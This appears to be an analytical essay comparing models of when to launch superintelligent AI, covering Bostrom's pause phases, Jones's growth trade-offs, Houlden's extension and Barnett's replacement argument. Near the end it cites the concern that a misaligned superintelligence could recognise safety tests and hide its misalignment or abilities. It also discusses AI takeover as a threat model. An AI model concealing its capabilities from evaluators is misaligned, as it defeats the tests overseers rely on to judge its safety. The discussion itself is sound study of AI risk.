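The impersonal view has uncomfortable consequences too. At a rate of one in a billion, the lives of everyone now alive barely affect the decision. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, objects to imposing massive, concrete harms on the living for speculative benefits that would take billions of years to arrive in full. He notes that experts disagree about what a housing policy will do over 20 or 30 years, and doubts that anyone can predict the effect of delaying AI over a billion years. Extinction is easier to predict than most outcomes because it is permanent, but Barnett also doubts that AI would cause such a permanent loss.

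### If AIs inherit the future

*Astronomical Waste* concerns disasters that would end all intelligent life from Earth. If a large enough asteroid hit the planet, life from Earth might never spread into space. Barnett argues that AI is different because AI systems that killed humanity would presumably still exist and could build a civilisation and settle the galaxy. This "catastrophe of replacement", as he calls it, would be a disaster for the 8 billion people alive, but it would not necessarily destroy the 10^23 or more lives in Bostrom's estimate. A utilitarian who doesn't care whether minds are made of cells or silicon therefore has to weigh the 8 billion against the people whom earlier AI would save, much as the person-affecting models do.

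Barnett would clearly wait one year to lower extinction risk by ten percentage points, but not ten years to lower it by one. His break-even rate is therefore between 0.1 and 10 points a year, a range that includes most of the person-affecting estimates. (He writes that nearly a billion people would die during a ten-year delay, but at current death rates the figure would be about 630 million.) His opposition to delay in practice depends more on his beliefs that AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction and that waiting would do little to reduce the risk.

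In the comments on Barnett's post, David Denkenberger objected that the argument works only if a future run by AIs would be worth almost exactly as much as one run by humans. So many future lives are at stake that a difference in value of one part in a billion would outweigh the present generation. Barnett replied that preventing an AI takeover now may only postpone it, in which case the benefit is extra time under human control on Earth, not a whole universe. Denkenberger answered that even if humans have a 99.9999999% chance of losing control eventually, the remaining chance of keeping it for good makes the stakes astronomical.

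Denkenberger's arithmetic is right, but it assumes that we know which future would be better. If an AI civilisation is as likely to be better than a human one as to be worse, by similar amounts, the expected difference is about zero, even though the actual difference could be huge. One possible reason to expect it to be worse is that the AIs might not be conscious, so nobody would enjoy what they build. Barnett thinks this argument gives biological brains a special status without justification. Another commenter, Dylan Richardson, thought AI minds might be much stranger than Barnett assumes, perhaps with only brief or disconnected experiences, or none that would lead them to build a civilisation. Nobody in the exchange had much evidence about what such minds would be like.

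Denkenberger's reply also doesn't restore a low break-even rate. Suppose a failed launch would lose only a fraction c of the future's value, because the AIs that replaced humanity would preserve the rest, while a background catastrophe before the launch would still lose everything. Binder's condition then becomes

−P′ > h(1/c − P)

With a background risk of 0.1% and a launch risk of 20%, the break-even rate is 0.08 percentage points a year if a failed launch loses the whole future. It rises to 0.18 points if a failed launch loses half of the future's value, and to 0.98 points if it loses a tenth. In that last case, a purely impersonal utilitarian would end up with almost exactly the 1% rule, even though the stakes are still astronomical. The rate is so high because waiting protects against a takeover that would lose a tenth of the future, but prolongs exposure to wars and plagues that could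 lose all of it.

This makes the value of AI successors far more important to the launch date than the exact size of the future. How the catastrophe happens also matters. Toby Tremlett pointed out in the same comments that people might use AI to build a biological weapon that killed everyone before AI systems could maintain themselves. The power stations would then stop, and so would the AIs. For such a disaster, c is close to 1 and Binder's original rate applies, even for someone content to leave the universe to machines.

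## Models that weigh risk against economic growth

The break-even rates above are based on lives and years of life, not income. Many governments and companies want advanced AI mainly because it could make people richer, and a pause would also delay those gains. Charles Jones's model in *The A.I. Dilemma* weighs extinction against consumption, so it shows how much risk greater wealth alone could justify.

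### How long to run the AI

Jones imagines a planner with an AI that raises consumption by a rate g each year but carries a constant yearly hazard δ of killing everyone. The planner runs it for T years and then switches it off for good. Starting from consumption c0, the planner chooses T to maximise

e^(−δT) × u(c0 × e^(gT))

The first factor is the chance that humanity survives. The second is the utility each survivor gets every year from the higher consumption. Population size and the discount rate only multiply the whole expression, so neither affects the best T. (To keep things simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once.)

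Running the AI for one more year raises utility by g × c × u′(c), but brings a probability δ of losing u(c). The planner should therefore stop when

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of life in the US at about $250,000 and puts yearly consumption at about $40,000 per person, a ratio of roughly 6. If the AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly hazard, g/δ is 10. The planner then keeps using the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their yearly consumption.

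That level of wealth depends on the curvature γ of the utility function. Jones applies constant relative risk aversion to consumption rather than to years of life, and adds a constant to utility so that being alive is better than being dead.

| Curvature (γ) | Years the AI runs | Growth in consumption | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
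| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the hazard is 2% a year instead of 1%, g/δ drops to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never switches the AI on under any of the three curvatures. Jones acknowledges that both hazard rates are made up.

### Why curvature matters so much

If today's consumption is set to 1, the utility of being alive today is 6 in all three cases. With logarithmic utility, consumption of c gives a utility of 6 + ln(c), which has no upper limit, so a large enough increase in consumption can justify almost any gamble. With a curvature of 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, so even infinite consumption could raise it only from 6 to 7. With a curvature of 3, the limit is 6.5. Because the possible gain in these last two cases is at most a sixth of current utility, a planner should not risk much of that utility to get it.

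Because of curvature, rich and poor people can also disagree about whether to run the AI. If the hazard is 2% and everyone has a curvature of 2, the average American would want the AI off, but anyone who consumes less than 86% of the American average would want it on, at least for a while. Jones concludes more generally that poorer people should be more willing to gamble, because extra consumption benefits them more.

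Economists can estimate curvature from how the value of life changes with income. Lashkari's slides on both of Jones's AI papers, *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* (2023), cite studies in which a 1% rise in income raises the value of life by 0.5% to 1%. (The printed date must be a mistake, since one of Jones's papers is from 2025.) These estimates imply a curvature of 0.3 to 0.8, well below the values that make Jones's planner cautious.

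Taken literally, such a low curvature gives absurd results. With a curvature of 0.5 and a hazard of 1%, expected utility grows without limit the longer the AI runs, so the planner never switches it off, even though extinction is then certain eventually. The estimates of curvature come from incomes that people have actually had, so they are weak evidence about the value of becoming 55 times richer. It seems more reasonable to doubt the extrapolation than to accept the gamble. Jones also finds it unappealing that a curvature of 1 or less makes any risk short of certain extinction acceptable in return for infinite consumption.

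### Adding longer lives

Jones's second model is closer to the launch models. The planner either adopts AI permanently, with a single launch risk at the start, or never adopts it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The planner also discounts the future at 1% a year, after allowing for births. The table gives the highest launch risk at which adopting AI is better than never adopting it.

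| Curvature | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

With a curvature of 2, halving the death rate justifies a much larger risk than raising consumption to infinity. Extra consumption soon adds little because utility has an upper limit, whereas an extra year of life is worth as much as the year before it. Deaths and discounting together reduce the value of the future by 2% a year, and halving the death rate lowers this to 1.5%. A steady stream of utility is then worth a third more, enough by itself to compensate for a 25% risk of losing it.

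Caring more about the future can lead Jones's planner to accept more risk. When Jones lowers the discount rate to slightly below zero, with infinite consumption and a curvature of 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7% to 3% if lives get no longer, but rises from 30% to 91% if the death rate halves. This rise is compatible with the earlier result that counting future generations favours waiting, because Jones's planner must choose now or never. Refusing would deny longer lives to every later generation, while a year's delay would postpone them by only a year. The 91%, like Bostrom's 97%, therefore doesn't show when to launch.

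A timing rule follows if the planner can also wait. Let U be the value of a successful launch today, U′ the extra value from each extra unit of consumption at launch, and g0 the 2% growth without AI. Waiting slightly longer is worthwhile when

−P′ > 0.02 × (1 − P) − [u(c) + (1 − P) × g0 × c × U′] / U

The first term on the right is the loss from postponing the launch. The bracket is what people gain from ordinary life and ordinary growth during the delay. With a launch risk of 1% and 10% growth after a successful launch, this gives the following break-even rates, in percentage points a year. Jones's paper does not include these rates.

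| Curvature | Death rate stays at 1% | Death rate halves | Death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.11 | 1.43 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.97 |

If AI only makes people richer, the break-even rate varies by a factor of nearly eight depending on the curvature of utility. If AI also gives them the 1,400-year lives that Bostrom assumes, the rate stays between 1 and 1.5 percentage points regardless of the curvature.

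### Pausing to make the AI safer

Jones mentions that delay might make AI safer but does not model this effect. Houlden's 2024 extension models it, lets consumption grow by 2% a year whenever the AI is off, and spreads the extinction risk over the years the AI runs.

Accounting for ordinary growth without AI is enough to make the planner much more cautious. With nearly logarithmic utility, 10% growth with AI and a 1% annual extinction risk, Houlden finds that the optimal time to keep AI running falls from 37 years to 15, which cuts the total extinction risk from 31% to 14%. The planner now stops when the extra eight percentage points of growth are no longer worth the risk. Solving for that point with a 5% discount rate also gives 15 years.

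Houlden then lets the planner pause before switching the AI on, during which research lowers the yearly hazard δ. Write V for the value of switching the AI on now and running it for the best length of time, and ρ for the discount rate. Waiting slightly longer is worthwhile when

−δ′ × S > ρV − u(c) − G

Here S is how much V rises for each unit by which research reduces the hazard, and G is the yearly gain in V from ordinary growth. As in the launch models, the right side is the net loss from waiting.

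The next table applies this condition to an AI that brings 30% growth and starts with a 1% hazard, as in Houlden's pause examples, with a 4% discount rate. The last column converts the required fall in the yearly hazard into a fall in the total risk of running the AI.

| Curvature | Best running time without a pause | Total risk | Fall in yearly hazard needed to justify waiting | Same fall in points of total risk |
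|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 years | 51% | 4.7% a year | 1.7 |
| 2 | 3.4 years | 3.3% | 6.9% a year | 0.23 |
| 3 | 1.3 years | 1.3% | 8.4% a year | 0.11 |

Curvature again greatly affects how much risk the planner accepts. In the first row, consumption grows about two billion-fold before the planner stops. Curvature has much less effect on how quickly research must reduce the hazard to justify a pause. If the hazard falls by 10% a year, a pause is worthwhile in all three rows. The best pause lasts about seven years with a curvature of 1 and about five with a curvature of 2.

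Houlden's published results were less favourable to pausing. He found that a six-month pause raised welfare only when utility was close to logarithmic, and that longer pauses did so only with fast safety progress and either low curvature or a low discount rate. His examples of beneficial pauses included one of 5 years, which cut the hazard from 1% to 0.6%, and one of 13 years, which cut it to 0.27%. In August 2025 he added a correction to the table of best pauses because the code had stopped at local optima. The corrected version finds worthwhile pauses that the table had missed.

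### The price of a pause

Governments put a price on small risks of death, which gives another way to find a break-even rate. US agencies value an average life at about $10 million. Jones (2025) points out in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that, at this value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than annual US output per person, which is about $85,000.

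Suppose a pause costs 5% of one year's output, or $4,250 a head. It breaks even if it lowers the launch risk by

4,250 / 10,000,000 = 0.0425 percentage points

That is about 1/45 of the 1.93 points in Bostrom's basic model at a launch risk of 20%, and about 1/13 of the 0.54 points that result from using real death rates. Someone who thinks a year of delay must bring a one-point fall in risk to be worthwhile is in effect valuing that year at $100,000 per person, which is more than the economy produces per person in that time.

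The thresholds differ because the 0.04 points cover only lost output, whereas Bostrom's figure reflects the deaths of people who would soon have been able to live very long lives. If a year of life is worth $250,000, a 1,400-year life would be worth $350 million. Each point of launch risk would then cost $3.5 million per person, and a fall in risk of about 0.001 points would offset the lost output. Adding lost output to Bostrom's model would therefore barely change its break-even rate. The case for a threshold of one or two points depends on whether a successful launch would greatly extend life soon enough to save people who would otherwise die during the wait.

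A 5% loss in one year could understate the economic cost. If a pause delays 10% growth by a year, people may be about 8% poorer in every later year than they would have been. Jones's second model includes that lasting loss. With a launch risk of 1% and no life extension, its break-even rate is 0.18 points if utility has a curvature of 2 and 0.71 points if utility is logarithmic. Growth alone can therefore push the break-even rate toward one point, but only for a planner who also thinks becoming vastly richer is worth a large risk of extinction.

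The US response to Covid-19 suggests a higher threshold than the official value of life does. Jones estimates that the US gave up about 4% of output to limit the disease, which had a mortality risk of around 0.3%. If that sacrifice had averted the entire risk, then at the same rate, a pause costing 5% of output would have to lower launch risk by about 0.4 percentage points. The comparison is rough, since Covid mainly killed old people and the restrictions prevented only some of the deaths. Jones does not argue that the country spent the right amount.

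His paper also recommends very large spending on safety. In its main example, the US spends 15.8% of output every year for a decade and reduces extinction risk from 1% to 0.67%. This looks far too expensive by the paper's own value of life. Reducing the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000 per person, but the programme would cost about $134,000 per person. The March 2025 version appears to count only one year of the ten-year programme's cost. At the effectiveness it assumes, spending a full year's output would reduce the risk by only a quarter of a percentage point, worth $25,000 per person, so the optimal spending in that example would be zero.

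Some spending on safety work is still justified if the work is more effective than that. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the US should spend at least 1% of its output on it, more than $310 billion a year. Ten years of this would cost about $8,500 per person and would pay for itself if it lowered extinction risk by a total of 0.085 percentage points.

### From small risks to extinction

The $10 million figure comes from payments for small risks, such as the extra $1,000 a worker might accept for a 1-in-10,000 chance of death. Nobody would agree to certain death for $10 million, so the price per unit of risk must rise as the risk grows. In Jones's first model, with a curvature of 2, a permanent 6.5% rise in consumption compensates for a 1% risk of immediate death. A 10% risk requires consumption to triple, and no amount of consumption is enough for a risk above 14%.

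Multiplying $10 million by a 20% launch risk would therefore badly understate how much people should be paid to accept it. A pause is easier to value because it reduces the risk only slightly. Valuing a reduction of 0.04 percentage points at the usual price is reasonable even when the launch risk is 20%, since people pay for the pause out of their present income and the life they might save is worth the same at any launch risk.

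Applying official values of life to extinction poses a harder problem, because they concern individual deaths, after which families and societies carry on. Jones's model, like Bostrom's basic model, treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the death of 10% of the population, though Jones acknowledges that many people would reject this. Lashkari also asks whether human extinction is the same as the death of every individual.

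If extinction is worse, a smaller reduction in risk should be enough to justify the economic cost of a pause. In one example in the spending paper, Jones adds a single future generation the size of the present one and assumes that each of its members has twice as much life to lose as an average American today. This triples the value of avoiding extinction. A pause that costs 5% of a year's output would then break even if it lowered extinction risk by about 0.014 percentage points.

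## Short and long pauses when safety progress changes speed

Most of the waits discussed so far come from models in which research removes the same proportion of the remaining launch risk every year. Real research probably speeds up and slows down, so Bostrom builds a multiphase model in the second half of his paper. In this model, the speed of progress depends on whether researchers already have the system they are trying to make safe.

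### A burst of progress, then a slowdown

Phase 1 lasts until developers have a system they could launch. Until then, safety researchers can study weaker systems and work on theory, but they don't know which algorithms the final system will use. Bostrom assumes moderate safety progress of 5% or 10% a year.

Phase 2 is a deliberate pause between having the system and launching it. For the first 0.3 years, researchers reduce the risk by 70% a year, because they can run the system under controlled conditions and find out how it fails. The rate drops to 25% a year for the next year, when they have made the easiest improvements but still have advanced AI to help them. It then falls to 5% or 10% a year for five years, and to 2% a year from then on, because only fundamental research and new designs are left.

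Bostrom keeps the 3% discounting, doubled quality of life and mild risk aversion from his earlier tables. He works out the best pause for eight scenarios, which differ in how long Phase 1 lasts and in whether the moderate speed of safety progress is 5% or 10%. In scenario 1, the system already exists and the moderate speed is 5%. The table below follows that scenario, starting from a launch risk of 20%.

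| Stage of the pause | Fall in risk at the start (points a year) | Fall in risk at the end (points a year) | Launch risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 3.6 months | 24.1 | 16.8 | 13.9% |
| Next year | 4.0 | 3.0 | 10.5% |
| Next five years | 0.54 | 0.41 | 8.1% |
| After that | 0.16 | – | – |

After 1.3 years, the break-even rate under Bostrom's settings is about 2.4 points a year. The risk falls by 3.0 points a year just before then and by 0.54 just after, so the best pause is 1.3 years.

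With real death rates and no discounting or risk aversion, the break-even rate at that point is only 0.61 points a year. The risk is falling by slightly less than that, 0.54 points a year, so the pause should still end at the same time. But if progress in the five-year stage is 10% instead of 5%, the risk is falling by 1.1 points a year at the start of that stage, and the best pause grows to between five and six years. In Binder's model, with a background existential risk of 0.1% a year, the best pause is about 33 years even at the slower speed.

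### Why the same three pauses keep appearing

Bostrom's table covers seven starting risks in each of the eight scenarios. Launching immediately is best in 12 of the 56 cases. Of the other 44 cases, 11 have a best pause of 3.6 months, 15 of 1.3 years and 6 of 6.3 years. Bostrom assumes that safety progress slows after each of these lengths of time.

Safety progress slows sharply at each of those dates, while the break-even rate changes smoothly. For a wide range of starting risks, waiting is therefore worthwhile until one of these slowdowns but not after it. In scenario 1, the optimal pause is exactly 3.6 months for any starting risk between about 3% and 12%, 1.3 years between 17% and 51%, and 6.3 years from 75% upwards.

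In the model, a pause should usually last until the initial burst of fast safety progress ends, and Bostrom chose when that happens. If the burst lasted six months, the best pause from a starting risk of 5% would also be six months. The model therefore cannot show that 1.3 years is a good length for a pause.

The risk at launch also varies between these pauses. In scenario 1, a 1.3-year pause lowers the risk from 50% to 26%. When the risk starts at 80%, the best pause is 6.3 years, and the risk at launch is still 32%.

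### The evidence for a burst

Bostrom gives reasons for expecting the burst but no measurements, and he chose the speeds and lengths of the stages as illustrations. The burst accounts for almost all of the pause. Without the two fast stages, a planner in scenario 1 who started from a 20% risk with steady progress of 5% a year would launch within about a month, at a risk of almost 20%. Even that month comes from the odd behaviour of the risk-aversion function close to zero.

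These reasons are plausible, since engineers usually learn more from testing a machine than from testing its predecessors, and they tend to find the easy faults first. Joe Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, also expects easy gains from an initial period of delay. He works at Anthropic but wrote the piece in a personal capacity. Assuming yearly deaths of 0.75% and a background existential risk of 0.1%, he calculates that delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. He thinks research could easily achieve that for some years, though perhaps not for decades. His range fits the rates derived earlier from real deaths and from Binder's model, but his confidence that research can achieve such reductions is a judgement, like Bostrom's.

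A sharp boundary between Phase 1 and Phase 2 is less plausible. If each new system closely resembles the one before, researchers can make many of the easy safety gains on earlier systems, which leaves fewer for the pause. If the last step in capability changes the system a lot, researchers will learn more from the finished system, but experimenting on it will also be more dangerous. Bostrom's stages include no risk of an accident during the pause.

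In *AI pause the case for ASAP*, Katja Grace lists the reasons people give for pausing later rather than now and finds them all questionable. One is the hope that the most advanced AI possible will help with safety research. Another is an implicit belief that the world has only a limited amount of "pausing credit" and should save it. Bostrom's calculation relies on the harm from delay and on faster safety progress once the system exists. It does not need the belief about pausing credit, since his planner can pause for as long as it likes.

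### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

In the scenarios so far, the date on which the system becomes available is fixed. Bostrom thinks this is fairly realistic because technical difficulty and competitive investment largely determine that date, whereas company leaders or governments might be able to choose how long to pause. He then lets the planner choose both the date and the length of the pause, by shortening Phase 1 to as little as zero.

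The resulting table measures launch dates from the day the system would have arrived by default, which makes many of the waits negative. In scenario 3, for example, Phase 1 would normally last five years, with safety progress of 5% a year. If the initial risk is 20%, the best wait is −3.7 years, meaning that the planner gets the system immediately, pauses for 1.3 years and launches 3.7 years before the system would otherwise have existed.

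Without the option to hurry, the best plan in that scenario is to pause for 9.4 months after the five years of Phase 1, and the launch risk is then about 9.4%. Hurrying brings the launch forward by four and a half years and raises the risk to 10.5%. Under Bostrom's settings, the earlier launch is well worth the added risk. The best launch comes before the default arrival date in 34 of the 42 cases in which Phase 1 takes any time.

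This is the basis for his advice to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Part of the argument holds however many people die while the world waits. Suppose the launch in scenario 3 is fixed at five years from now and the risk starts at 20%. If developers take all five years to reach the capability, the risk at launch is 15.5%. If they reach it immediately and spend the five years studying the finished system, the risk is 8.6%. The same number of people die during the wait in both cases, so even somebody who cares mainly about future generations should prefer to hurry and then pause.

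But hurrying reduces the risk only if developers then pause. If they hurry and launch at once, the risk is 20%, compared with 15.5% if they take five years. Judged by launch risk alone, hurrying is better only if the chance that developers keep to the full pause is above about 40%. The model also assumes that haste does not make the first version of the system more dangerous, and that researchers can make full use of the burst without years of preparation. Both assumptions make hurrying look better, and Bostrom doesn't defend either at length.

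There are good reasons to doubt that the pause would happen. A system that could do most paid work would be worth an enormous amount to its owner, so developers would have to hold back when doing so would cost them the most. One reader of Bostrom's paper compared the strategy to accelerating towards a cliff and pulling the handbrake at the last possible second. The LessWrong post *Pausing AI ASAP is preferable* argues that an agreement to pause later would lead companies to push capabilities as far as they can beforehand. That rush would be beneficial in Bostrom's model, but only because the same planner controls both the rush and the later pause.

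Bostrom most favors a pause in which the leading developer "burns" its lead by using its head start over competitors for extra safety work. This needs no regulator and ends on its own when a competitor catches up. He estimates that current leads are a few months long. That might cover the first stage of Phase 2, but a pause of 1.3 years would require competitors to stop too. Carlsmith adds that leads may be small if every developer races to gain one it can burn.

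The advice to hurry is also weaker with real death rates. In the model, an extra year of Phase 1 with progress of 10% lowers the risk at the end of a 1.3-year pause from 10.5% to 9.4%. That drop of about one percentage point is too small to justify the extra year under Bostrom's settings, but it is more than the 0.61 points needed with real death rates and no discounting. In the model, it makes no difference whether researchers take the extra year before the system exists or add it to the pause, as long as the rate of progress is the same.

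### Judging a pause as a whole

Relying on the break-even rate can lead to launching too early when progress has stalled but will recover, as in the earlier case of the delayed breakthrough. A similar mistake can happen in Phase 1, because faster progress is still to come.

The right comparison is then between launching now and launching at the end of the whole pause. Write P₀ for the launch risk today and P_T for the risk after a pause of T years. In Bostrom's basic model, with no discounting, the pause is worthwhile if E(T) is greater than E(0), which simplifies to

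1 − P_T − m1/m0 > e^(m0·T) × (1 − P₀ − m1/m0)

1 − P − m1/m0 is the surplus from launching over never launching, as a share of a 1,400-year life. People die throughout the pause, so the surplus per survivor has to grow by a factor of e^(m0·T) to make up for these deaths.

For example, suppose the launch risk stays at 20% for two years while researchers build better tools, then falls to 12% in the third year. By the test above, a three-year pause is worthwhile if it brings the risk below 14.0%, so this pause is worthwhile. After two years without progress, the case for continuing is even stronger, because one more year needs to bring the risk down only to 18.0%.

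The break-even rate is still useful as an average. If launch risk starts at 20%, it has to fall by an average of 1.95 percentage points a year to justify a one-year pause, 2.00 for a three-year pause and 2.05 for a five-year pause. These rates are all close to the 1.93 points derived for a very short wait. When the progress happens within the pause doesn't matter, as long as nobody launches before the end. But it is hard to know that a stall will be temporary, since people who want to keep waiting can always promise a breakthrough next year.

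A pause can also be too long even if it is better than launching today. In the version of the multiphase model where progress in the five-year stage is 10% a year, a pause of 6.3 years cuts the risk from 20% to 6.2%, which is better than launching today in the basic model. But the first 1.3 years already cut the risk to 10.5%. In the basic model, launching at that point is better than waiting five more years, even if the wait removed all the remaining risk. The early gains outweigh the loss from the extension, so a planner should compare each extension with launching at the point where it would begin, as well as with launching today.

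### The longest pause that could pay

Setting P_T to zero gives a formula for the basic model's longest justifiable waits, such as the nine years or so from a launch risk of 20%:

T_max = (1/m0) × ln[(1 − m1/m0) / (1 − m1/m0 − P₀)]

For that risk, the exact figure is 40 × ln(0.971/0.771), or 9.2 years.

The table gives this limit for other starting risks and other ways of counting. The column for real deaths is a rough estimate that uses United Nations projections and otherwise follows the basic model. For the impersonal view, the limit in Binder's model is −ln(1 − P₀)/h, where h is the background existential risk.

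| Launch risk now | Basic model | Real deaths | Impersonal, h = 1% a year | Impersonal, h = 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 months | 1.4 years | 1 year | 10 years |
| 5% | 2.1 years | 7 years | 5 years | 51 years |
| 20% | 9.2 years | 24 years | 22 years | 223 years |
| 50% | 29 years | 50 years | 69 years | 693 years |

At low risks, using real deaths more than triples the limit, but the difference shrinks for longer pauses because people now alive grow old. On the impersonal view, the limit depends almost entirely on h. With a background risk of 1% a year, this limit is close to the one for real deaths at a launch risk of 20%, even though only the impersonal calculation counts future generations.

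These are outer limits, since no real pause would remove all the risk, but they can still rule out some proposals. For example, someone who puts the launch risk at 5% and counts only people now alive cannot consistently support a 20-year pause for safety reasons.

Giving up a modest part of the expected benefit also allows a much longer wait. The reader who recoded the basic model for the comments on Bostrom's post asked how long people would wait if they were willing to sacrifice 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the wait lengthens from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch drops from 18.6% to about 6%. The wait grew by at least four years in every case in the original table, and by 10 to 20 years in many.

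The reader fixed the size of the sacrifice in advance, so the result does not show that future generations are worth 112 years of each person's life. The sacrifice achieves nothing in cases where research makes no progress. Where research makes progress, several more years of safety work lead to only a small loss by selfish calculations, and a little concern for anyone else is enough to outweigh it.

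### If death rates change during the pause

The death rate may change once developers have a system that is almost ready to launch. Bostrom thinks a sudden change would more likely be for the worse, because advanced AI could spread dangerous weapons or help start a war, while new medicines take years to get through clinical trials and reach most of the world. He models changes in both directions. The table shows his results for scenario 1, in which the pause begins immediately.

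| Starting risk | 2.5% die each year | Only 0.07% die each year | Only 0.07% die each year, 1.5% discounting | 5% die each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | now | 1.1 months | 3.6 months | now |
| 5% | 3.6 months | 4.9 months | 1.3 years | 2.9 months |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 5.1 years | 6.6 months |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 18.0 years | 33.8 years | 2.6 years |
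| 95% | 6.3 years | 24.7 years | 41.2 years | 5.0 years |

The 0.07% death rate in the second and third columns is the rate Bostrom expects after a successful launch, so superintelligence has no advantage in length of life there. Yet the best pause from a 20% risk is only 1.3 years in the second column, because of the discount rate. Hardly anyone dies during the pause, but people are waiting for a life twice as good, and the model takes 3% a year off its value. Halving the discount rate lengthens the pause to 5.1 years. With no discounting or risk aversion, the break-even rate would be only about 0.03 points a year once the risk had fallen to 10.5%, so even very slow research would justify waiting.

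Today's death rate of 0.76% is closer to the 0.07% that Bostrom assumes after a hypothetical medical breakthrough than to the 2.5% in his main table. For a pause starting soon, the best lengths for the present population are therefore probably closer to those in the second column than the first. From a starting risk of 50%, the best pause could last several years instead of 1.3.

Expecting a medical breakthrough could also justify a longer wait. Bostrom calculates that if people became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, fewer lives would be lost in a 50-year wait than in a ten-year wait at present. It might then make sense to launch only after half a century of safety research. The expected breakthrough would save nobody in the first five years, but far fewer people would die in each later year of waiting.

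One reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, even though he says it could considerably delay the best launch date. The complaint is fair, since his paper makes detailed assumptions about the speed of safety research but considers life extension without superintelligence only in a sensitivity test. In reply to another comment, Bostrom wrote that progress in longevity medicine has been slow and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He saw this as one more reason to pause as late as possible, though it also means that a long pause might lead to fewer deaths than his main tables imply.

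### Launching according to test results

In all these calculations, the planner knows the launch risk and sets the launch date in advance. Real developers would be unsure of the risk and would learn more about it during the pause. Bostrom's last model therefore replaces the fixed date with a rule for deciding whether to launch or keep waiting based on safety test results.

The system's initial launch risk, before any reductions from Phase 1, is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Research lowers the true risk on the same schedule as before. Each time the risk falls by another 20% of its value, researchers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The planner then updates the odds of the seven possibilities using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence.

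In scenario 1, the first test comes after about ten weeks. By then, research has lowered the average risk from 50% to 40%. The planner's estimate drops to 24% if the system passes and rises to 64% if it fails. A single result is quite informative, but the tests cannot separate moderately dangerous systems from safe ones. A system whose risk started at 20% passes the first three tests about two times in three, while one that started at 80% does so about one time in ten.

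Under the best rule, developers launch soon after good results and wait after bad ones. In scenario 1, the average pause is 1.4 years for a system whose true initial risk was 1%, and 8.9 years for one whose risk was 99%. Developers delay even the safe system because they don't know at first that it is safe.

Bostrom compares this rule with the best fixed pause for a planner who is equally uncertain but has no tests. The table gives two of his eight scenarios, which differ only in the speed of progress in the five-year stage.

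| | Scenario 1 (5% a year) | Scenario 2 (10% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Average pause without tests | 3.90 years | 6.30 years |
| Average pause with tests | 5.05 years | 4.23 years |
| Average launch risk without tests | 22.9% | 15.4% |
| Average launch risk with tests | 20.6% | 16.9% |
| Gain in expected utility | 3.58% | 2.95% |

In scenario 1, testing lengthens the average pause because the planner delays dangerous systems for much longer. In scenario 2, it shortens the average pause by two years, because systems that pass no longer have to wait the full 6.3 years, but it raises the average launch risk by 1.5 points. Under Bostrom's settings, launching two years earlier is worth that extra risk. It would not be worth it to a planner who used real death rates without discounting, and even less so to one who counted future generations. These planners could use the same tests but would demand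 better results before launching.

The pauses without tests don't match Bostrom's earlier table. The seven possible risks average 50%, and without tests only the average affects expected utility. The best fixed pauses should therefore be the same as for a known risk of 50%, which the earlier table lists as 1.3 years in scenario 1 and 4.1 years in scenario 2. Bostrom presumably changed a setting between the two calculations. The comparisons within each scenario may still be sound, but these pauses can't be compared with the earlier ones.

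The gains from testing look small partly because tests are rare in the model. In scenario 1, researchers run the first three tests within 20 months and the fourth after six years, and the fifth would not come until nearly year 17. Real developers could test far more often, and Bostrom notes that they could also learn from the results what to fix. Both would make testing more valuable than it is in his model.

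Bostrom's other main assumption, that more dangerous systems always fail tests more often, makes testing look too reliable. Häggström, criticising a different essay, points out that a misaligned superintelligence might understand its situation well enough to hide its misalignment or its abilities. If the most dangerous systems can recognise a test and behave well during it, a pass is much weaker evidence of safety, and a planner who followed Bostrom's rule would launch some of the worst systems early.

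Carlsmith favours a similar approach on a larger scale. He would have developers meet a safety standard before each new level of capability, and let regulators adjust the standard if, for instance, unapproved projects are catching up. He thinks it is misleading to imagine one long pause that solves the problem, after which development resumes as before. He also warns against demanding something close to formal proof of safety, because the world remains exposed to other existential risks while the restriction lasts.

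A rule like this works only if the people in charge follow it when the results arrive. Bostrom worries that they might keep putting off the launch, like a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but keeps delaying. This could happen even if nobody goes back on their own plan. People who are neither very old nor very sick have good reason to prefer a launch some decades away, so if such people are always in charge, each new group may postpone it again.

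## Dangers that build up during the wait

In the timing models, people die of ordinary causes and other catastrophes may strike during the wait, but AI does no harm until someone launches superintelligence. That assumption becomes less plausible as AI systems improve. One way a pause could backfire, according to Bostrom, is by prolonging exposure to the dangers of existing AI, which a more advanced system might have helped to control. He accounts for this only roughly, in the calculation that doubles the death rate.

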